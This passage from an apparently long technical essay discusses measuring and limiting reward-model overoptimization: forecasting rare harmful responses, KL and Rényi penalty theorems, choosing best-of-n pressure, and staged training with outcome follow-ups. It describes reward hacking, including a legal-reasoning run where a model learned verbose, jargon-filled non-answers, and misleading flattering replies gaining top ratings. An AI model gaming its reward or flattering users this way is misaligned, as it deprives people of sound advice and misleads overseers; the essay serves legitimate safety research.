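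Their explanation applies directly to ratings. If a rare kind of prompt is much riskier than the rest, a small evaluation set may include none of them, and a line fitted to the common kinds can't predict the risk of the rare one. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, and a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The forecast can also be too high or too low when the tail curves away from a straight line.

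Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to reduce the forecast's error. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so they suggest checking it with measurements not used in training. A developer who trained an assistant to make its benefit forecastable would face the same problem.

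Angell and colleagues used a method that looks similar but extrapolates less. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer (the risk) for each of 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using the importance sampling described in the previous section. They then took 30% of the rewordings as evaluation prompts and predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 1 evaluation prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 new prompts does too.

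The predictions matched the held-out prompts well. But the formula uses only observed risks, so it gives zero probability to any risk above the highest one, and the held-out set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set. The rewordings also appear to have been split at random, which would put versions of nearly every request in both sets.

Their own results show why the assumption of unchanging prompts matters. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for one rewording of it. A small change in how people phrase their questions could therefore invalidate either forecast.

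The same problem limits a third approach. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages. They keep the most extreme responses in a set, for example the top tenth, generate new prompts close to the ones that produced them, and repeat. Three stages that each keep a tenth reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. This took as few as 200 evaluations for behaviours such as extremely long answers. The probabilities apply only to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in deployment.

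Each method lacks something it would need to forecast benefit. The method of Jones and colleagues requires a probability for every prompt, which a computer can calculate in moments, but measuring benefit takes weeks and requires a person. The method of Angell and colleagues requires a judge that recognises harm in the text. A judge of benefit would have to predict how advice turns out, and the developer could check those predictions only against real outcomes. The staged search requires a new measurement after every stage, so with a three-week follow-up, three stages would take more than two months.

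A more practical use of these methods is to forecast how common a harmful kind of response will be under more prompts or harder selection. The developer identifies such a kind, such as flattering replies to people in a dispute, and measures its average benefit by following up with a few dozen people. Multiplying that average by the forecast frequency gives the kind's contribution to average benefit. This works only for kinds the developer already knows about, and the developer has to repeat the forecast as training changes the model.

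Finance has a method closer to the developer's question. The marginal expected shortfall is a bank's average loss when the whole market does extremely badly. Expected benefit at extreme ratings has the same mathematical form, since both are averages of one quantity when a related one is extreme. Padoan, Rizzelli and Schiavone (2023), in *Marginal expected shortfall inference under multivariate regular variation*, give an estimator for extreme cases, with a correction for bias and confidence intervals. The estimator assumes that the quantities have heavy tails of a regular form. *Estimation of the marginal expected shortfall under asymptotic independence* (2017) addresses the case in which the two quantities are rarely extreme together, as with correlated bell curves. Either method could give a developer a principled way to extrapolate a smooth curve, but neither would help with a rare kind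 of response that appears only beyond the sample.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The conclusion can change depending on where the top band begins. In the running example, average benefit is 1.25 in the top 10%, 0.29 in the top 1% and 2.0 in the top 0.01%. A developer hoping for good news could truthfully report only the first or last figure, and someone looking for a problem could try thresholds until one showed a drop. If five thresholds each have a 5% chance of falsely showing a drop, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 23%, though it is lower when the bands overlap.

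The developer can prevent this by writing the analysis down before any outcomes arrive. A plan for best-of-100 might read:

1. Rank responses by the reward model's score after subtracting each prompt's average, and place the boundaries at the top 10% and top 1%.
2. Fit a weighted straight line to the outcomes below the top 1%, and test whether the top 1% falls below it, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.
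3. Only if it does, test whether the top 1% also falls below the next 9%. Testing in this order keeps the overall chance of a false downturn at 5%.
4. Estimate the benefit of best-of-4, 16 and 100, with intervals that cluster by prompt and person.
5. Recalculate every result with the missing outcomes set to the worst and best plausible values.
6. State the smallest shortfall that would change the decision about training.

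A developer who doesn't know where a downturn might begin can split the prompts in half at random, search one half for the threshold with the clearest drop, and test that threshold once on the other half. The first half's estimate of the drop is exaggerated for the same reason that the winning response's rating is, so only the second half's estimate should go in the report. Other patterns are worth recording as ideas for the next study.

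### Reporting a null result

If the test finds no shortfall, the report should say how large a shortfall the study could have missed. A common standard is the smallest shortfall that the study had an 80% chance of detecting. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, this is about 2.5 times the standard error of the estimated shortfall (1.64 for the 5% plus 0.84 for the 80%).

Without misleading responses, outcomes in the top 1% would vary much less, and 200 follow-ups there would give a standard error of 0.05. The line's prediction would still have a standard error of 0.15, so the standard error of the gap would be 0.16 and the smallest detectable shortfall would be about 0.39. Most of the uncertainty comes from the line, which suggests moving some follow-ups from the top band to the middle ones.

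Best-of-100 takes 63% of its responses from the top 1%, so an undetected shortfall of 0.39 there would reduce its benefit from 2.01 to about 1.76. That is still well above the benefit of best-of-16, which would be about 1.35 with the same shortfall. The null result would therefore support choosing best-of-100 over best-of-16 even if the study had missed a shortfall of that size.

If misleading responses have a benefit of −2, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting them once they made up a tenth of the top band, or 0.1% of all responses. A simple random sample of 400 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any misleading responses, so finding no significant downturn in that sample would mean very little.

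Some harms can be recognised in individual cases, such as a lost job that followed directly from the advice. If none of the 200 people in the top band reports such a harm, the developer can be 95% confident that these harms affect fewer than about 1.5% of responses in that band. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of follow-ups, and it assumes that people who did not reply fared no worse than those who did.

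A null result applies only to the ratings and kinds of response the study covered. A kind of misleading reply that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about four times among the 40,000 rated responses, and only about two of those would have a measured outcome. The study could easily miss it, even though stronger selection could make it common.

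## Deciding how far to train and watching for divergence

A developer that has studied outcomes should train no further than the strongest optimization pressure at which it has measured benefit and found it still rising. For example, a developer with good data up to best-of-16 and almost none beyond it should stop at best-of-16, even if benefit is still rising there, because a rare kind of misleading response may start to get the highest ratings just past the last measurement.

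### Best-of-10 or best-of-100

Suppose the developer in the running example has to choose between best-of-10 and best-of-100. The two are compared in the table, which gives ratings and benefit in standard deviations above the average ordinary response.

| | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the chosen response | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Expected benefit if errors were only noise | 1.23 | 2.01 |
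| Expected benefit in the example | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| Standard error with 400 follow-ups | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Chance that the chosen response is misleading | 5% | 34% |

Best-of-10 has better outcomes than best-of-100 by 0.39, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Someone who saw only the ratings would choose best-of-100 and generate ten times as many responses. Stopping early also loses little here, because the benefit peaks at about 1.2 near best-of-20 and best-of-10 achieves about 90% of that.

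Best-of-10 still raises the share of misleading replies from 0.5% to 5%. If those replies cause people to lose their jobs, the developer may want to limit that share separately, and best-of-4, where the share is 2%, may be the better choice despite its lower average benefit.

For reinforcement learning, the developer can express the limit as a score. Best-of-10 raises the average score by about 1.6 standard deviations, so training should pause when the model's average score has risen that far. The developer then has to measure outcomes for the trained model, because reinforcement learning may reach the same score with different responses than best-of-10.

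### What a KL penalty guarantees

Many developers rely on a KL penalty or cap instead of measuring outcomes. They expect a model that stays close to its starting point to give responses that the reward model can judge accurately. Kwa and colleagues treat each score as benefit plus error and prove four theorems about when this approach works.

When scores are heavy-tailed, keeping the KL divergence from the starting policy small can completely fail to limit the average score. Some policy always exists with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Those responses score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how many times more probable those responses have become. With a heavy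 tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises.

Suppose a model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Training it to give such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original model. Training it to give responses that score above a million once in 100,000 times also raises the average by 15, but with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

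If benefit has a light tail, it gets almost none of this gain, because a small divergence can change its average only slightly. For a bell curve, the √(2K) limit allows at most 0.55 standard deviations at 0.15 nats and 0.02 at 0.0003 nats. A further theorem extends the argument from distributions in general to language models. A model can reproduce any distribution of texts by choosing each token with the right probability, and the score depends only on the finished text.

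These theorems show that such policies exist, but a training run may never sample responses that rare. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise the score and the divergence together. They are more pessimistic about capping KL divergence. Once the average score is large, they argue, a model at its cap gains more by giving up quality than by exploiting errors less often, so the benefit probably ends up near where it started. They support this argument with a simple model but have not proved it.

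The fourth theorem is reassuring. If benefit and error are independent and light-tailed, and benefit has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty gains benefit without limit as the penalty coefficient β falls to zero. In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.8, that policy raises ratings by 1/β standard deviations and benefit by 0.8/β. At β = 0.5, ratings rise by 2 standard deviations and benefit by 1.6, at a KL divergence of 2 nats.

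The theorem is slightly too broad as stated, because the paper's definition of light tails includes exponential errors. With exponential error averaging 1, no best policy exists once β is below 1, because the penalised score can rise without limit. As β falls towards 1, benefit with a standard deviation of 1 rises by at most one standard deviation.

Independence matters even more than light tails. In the running example every tail is light, but the misleading replies get high ratings and have low benefit. The next table shows the policy that scores best on the ratings under a KL penalty.

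| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average rating | Share misleading | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 6% | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 1.32 | 1.7 | 14% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.3 | 25% | 0.71 |
| 0.33 | 4.31 | 3.1 | 40% | 0.62 |

At 1.32 nats, the penalised policy has moved about as far as best-of-10 (1.40 nats). It has a higher average rating (1.7 against 1.6) but much lower benefit (0.75 against 1.08). The penalty steers training towards the largest gain in rating per nat, and here misleading replies earn high ratings with little divergence. A smaller penalty coefficient makes this worse until the divergence is so large that excellent ordinary replies begin to dominate.

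A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by clipping scores to a fixed range, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards is penalized no more for a huge loss than for one that just reaches the lower limit. Clipping also wouldn't help in the running example, because the misleading replies don't have extreme scores.

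### Rényi penalties

Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the multiples themselves and then takes the logarithm, so a few enormous multiples dominate it. In the example with scores above 1,000, 1% of the trained model's responses had become ten million times more probable, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and an order-2 Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats. With scores above a million, the KL divergence falls almost to zero, while the order-2 Rényi divergence rises to 18.4 nats.

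*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that capping Rényi divergence limits how far the average proxy score can rise. The proof covers scores whose tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, including many heavy-tailed scores but not those with power-law tails. A similar limit applies to best-of-n.

The limit is loose: for tails like e^(−√x), it allows a gain of nearly nine times the typical scale of the scores even if the model hasn't moved. More importantly, it applies only to the proxy, not to benefit. Raising the share of misleading replies in the running example from 0.5% to 50% produces a KL divergence of 1.96 nats and an order-2 Rényi divergence of 3.9 nats. The Rényi penalty discourages this shift more strongly, but it would be just as large for the same increase in an equally rare kind of excellent advice.

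The paper's results with a stronger proxy are encouraging. A small reward model trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, while a larger reward model not used in training supplied the gold score. To create heavy tails artificially, the researchers raised the size of each training score to a power of up to 10, which preserved the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when a model attacked a reward model with nonsensical token sequences.

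Part of this difference may come from the penalty's strength. All the runs used the same coefficient, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs faced a stricter penalty. The experiments also didn't measure how the responses affected people.

### Choosing the pressure from true scores

Penalties limit movement but don't locate the peak. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for it directly. It takes a set of responses with both proxy scores and true scores, and converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n picks a response at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Raising n slightly moves weight towards responses above the percentile e^(−1/n), which are roughly the top 1/n, and away from the rest. HedgeTune finds the n at which this shift stops adding true reward:

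∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. In the running example the answer is about 20. The equation also holds at the bottom of a trough, and benefit there has one, so the developer should check that benefit falls on both sides of the solution.

A gentler method picks among the n candidates with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Its average benefit peaks when the covariance between score and benefit is zero among the responses it picks. The same holds for the best policy under a KL penalty. As the penalty weight β falls, average benefit rises as long as the covariance is positive among that policy's responses. The covariance is therefore useful to monitor during training. Benefit can still be rising when the correlation is low but positive, while a negative correlation means that further optimization will lower benefit. To measure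 the covariance, the developer needs outcomes for the current model's own responses and has to subtract each prompt's average score and average benefit first.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are percentiles, it comes within 0.007 nats of the best policy under a KL penalty with the same average score. A developer could use it to sample the responses that training at a given β aims for, and measure their outcomes, before training.

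In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a prompt. From around n = 50, choosing λ well gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, the true scores came from an established reward model, which had scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in total, whereas an outcome study provides a few hundred true scores. They suggest a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model as a source of true scores, but a judge that scores flattery as highly as people do would put the peak in true reward in the wrong place.

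### How much divergence the comparisons can support

A reward model trained on few comparisons should presumably support less optimization than one trained on many. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much less. They assume that gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that M comparisons between responses are available, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. Whatever the method, the gain in gold reward from a KL budget of K nats is then at most

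σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum is the limit that KL divergence places on any bell curve. The second comes from counting relevant responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and they give the policy no information about any others. The gain therefore can't exceed what the best of about 2pM random draws would provide. They advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

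To test this, Aouad and colleagues labelled up to 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each number of comparisons, M, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the smallest proxy's results don't clearly distinguish it from the square-root curve. For the larger proxies, the square-root curve fitted better.

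These fits describe the height of the peak. The advice on where to set K comes from the theory, and using it requires a value for p, which nobody has measured for a real assistant. Finding the peaks also required gold scores for every candidate response. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

The formula accounts only for errors a reward model makes because it has seen too few comparisons. If the people making the comparisons share a preference for flattery, a million more comparisons will teach the reward model that preference more accurately, and log(pM) will rise while benefit falls. A developer can set one limit from the formula and another from measured outcomes, and stop training at whichever comes first.

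### Training in stages

Because a kind of reply that was too rare to study can become common during training, the developer has to repeat a smaller version of the study as the model changes:

1. Train until the average score has risen by a fixed amount, such as half a standard deviation, and save the model.
2. Give both the saved model and the previous one a new set of prompts, and sample the top-scoring responses more heavily, recording the probabilities.
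3. Assign the responses to people at random and follow up their outcomes.
4. Compare the two models' average benefit, and estimate the covariance between score and benefit within the new model's responses.
5. Continue only if benefit has risen and the covariance is still positive.

With about 200 people per model, a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one between best-of-10 and best-of-100. Detecting smaller falls takes many more people, so very short stages are wasteful. A fall only in the top-scoring responses is also a warning, even if the overall average is still rising, because the next stage will make those responses more common.

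*EvalStop* (2026) automates a similar decision for a service that runs many training jobs. It stops a job after a set number of consecutive declines in a downstream evaluation and keeps the best version saved so far. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, but this was in a simulator whose training curves followed a formula. Waiting for several declines makes sense when an evaluation takes minutes. With a three-week follow-up, each extra decline adds three weeks, so a developer would do better to measure enough people to act on one clear decline.

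*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping training early, when a detector signaled reward hacking, improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama model more than a KL penalty did. The paper attributes this to the penalty limiting useful changes to the model. GPT-4 judged the results, so they show that a good detector can work better than a restriction on all changes, but only by one model's standards.

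### Early signs in a legal-reasoning run

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used a bad proxy to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly. The training method compared eight answers to each question and reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. Over 476 steps, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

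The decline began early. The table shows three checkpoints from the first tenth of the run, with accuracy measured on 84 questions kept out of training.

| Step | Logged KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

The drop to 44% is only five questions and could be chance. The drop to 33% is 14 questions, about twice the standard error, so step 45 is the first point at which a monitor could reasonably have raised an alarm. By then the proxy reward had barely begun to rise, and it later averaged about 1.0 over the second half of the run. The logged KL divergence also looked negligible, but it may be misleading. If it is an average per token, as training software often reports, the divergence over a whole answer was between 1 and 2 nats.

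Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a rolling correlation between the proxy reward and a true reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Ordinary noise would keep this correlation well below 1 even for a healthy signal, so the value near 1 that they expect is too high. In this run it stayed around zero from the start, often dipped below, and ended at −0.02. The proxy had no link with correctness for training to break, and computing the correlation before the first step would probably have shown this.

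The average true reward did not reflect most of the harm to people who needed an answer. Before training, the model answered 90% of the questions, and 50% of all its responses were correct and 40% wrong, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards it answered only 11%, but the average was still about +0.04 because the reward scores a missing answer as halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. The developer of an advice assistant must likewise decide how to score a reply that is pleasant but contains no advice.

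Most of the collapse came from the missing answers. The proxy rewarded length even beyond the 256-token limit on each response, so responses grew until the limit cut off their last line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. They used one model and one random seed.

Two of their alarms failed. One measured how much more the proxy had risen than the true reward, but it took its healthy baseline from the first tenth of training, when accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. The other scored how lawyerly a response looked. That score depended mostly on length, which the proxy rewarded, so it rose almost to its maximum and could no longer distinguish one response from another. An alarm has to measure something the training doesn't reward, and its baseline has to come from before training.

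### When outcomes arrive after the training is over

The legal run took about four hours, and the correct answers were available immediately. Advice takes weeks or months to show its effects, so five stages would take about three and a half months with a three-week follow-up at each, or two and a half years with a six-month follow-up. Few developers would wait that long, and if best-of-10 really does add a full standard deviation of benefit, everyone who gets advice in the meantime would go without it.

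The developer can avoid much of the delay by separating training from release. It can train several stages ahead, save each version, and release only the latest one with measured outcomes. The later versions need follow-ups with a small group of consenting people. The developer may have to discard these versions, which wastes computing time but harms few people.

Fast intermediate outcomes could shorten the wait further. A day after the conversation, the developer can ask whether the person sent the message or booked the meeting, and how the manager reacted. An expert can check the advice against a rubric within an hour. A model can also simulate what happens next, as in the hindsight feedback that kept utility rising in the simulated shop. These measures catch large failures quickly. In Netflix's experiments, decisions made after two weeks nearly always matched those made after two months.

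One objection to intermediate outcomes is that they are also proxies. Judging the advice in the UK trial by whether people followed it would have led to the wrong conclusion that it worked, as would judging the CAST drugs by patients' heartbeats. An intermediate outcome may also track benefit for the starting model's advice but stop doing so after training. For instance, confident advice may get people to act sooner without helping them make better decisions.

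Using a fast outcome to choose among ten saved models puts little optimization pressure on it, but rewarding the model for it over thousands of training steps would invite the same divergence seen with ratings. A sensible rule is to end a stage early when a fast outcome is bad, but never to train past the limit set by slow outcomes because a fast outcome is good. If people report within a day that the meeting went badly, the developer can stop at once, but if they report that it went well, the developer still has to check whether their workload is lighter three weeks later.

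The developer can also use the slow outcomes to check the fast ones. When the results for each stage arrive, the developer compares them with the predictions based on the next-day answers, and makes a separate comparison for the top-scoring responses. If the predictions were accurate for the first two stages and too optimistic for the third, the fast measure has begun to diverge, and the developer should stop relying on it for later stages.
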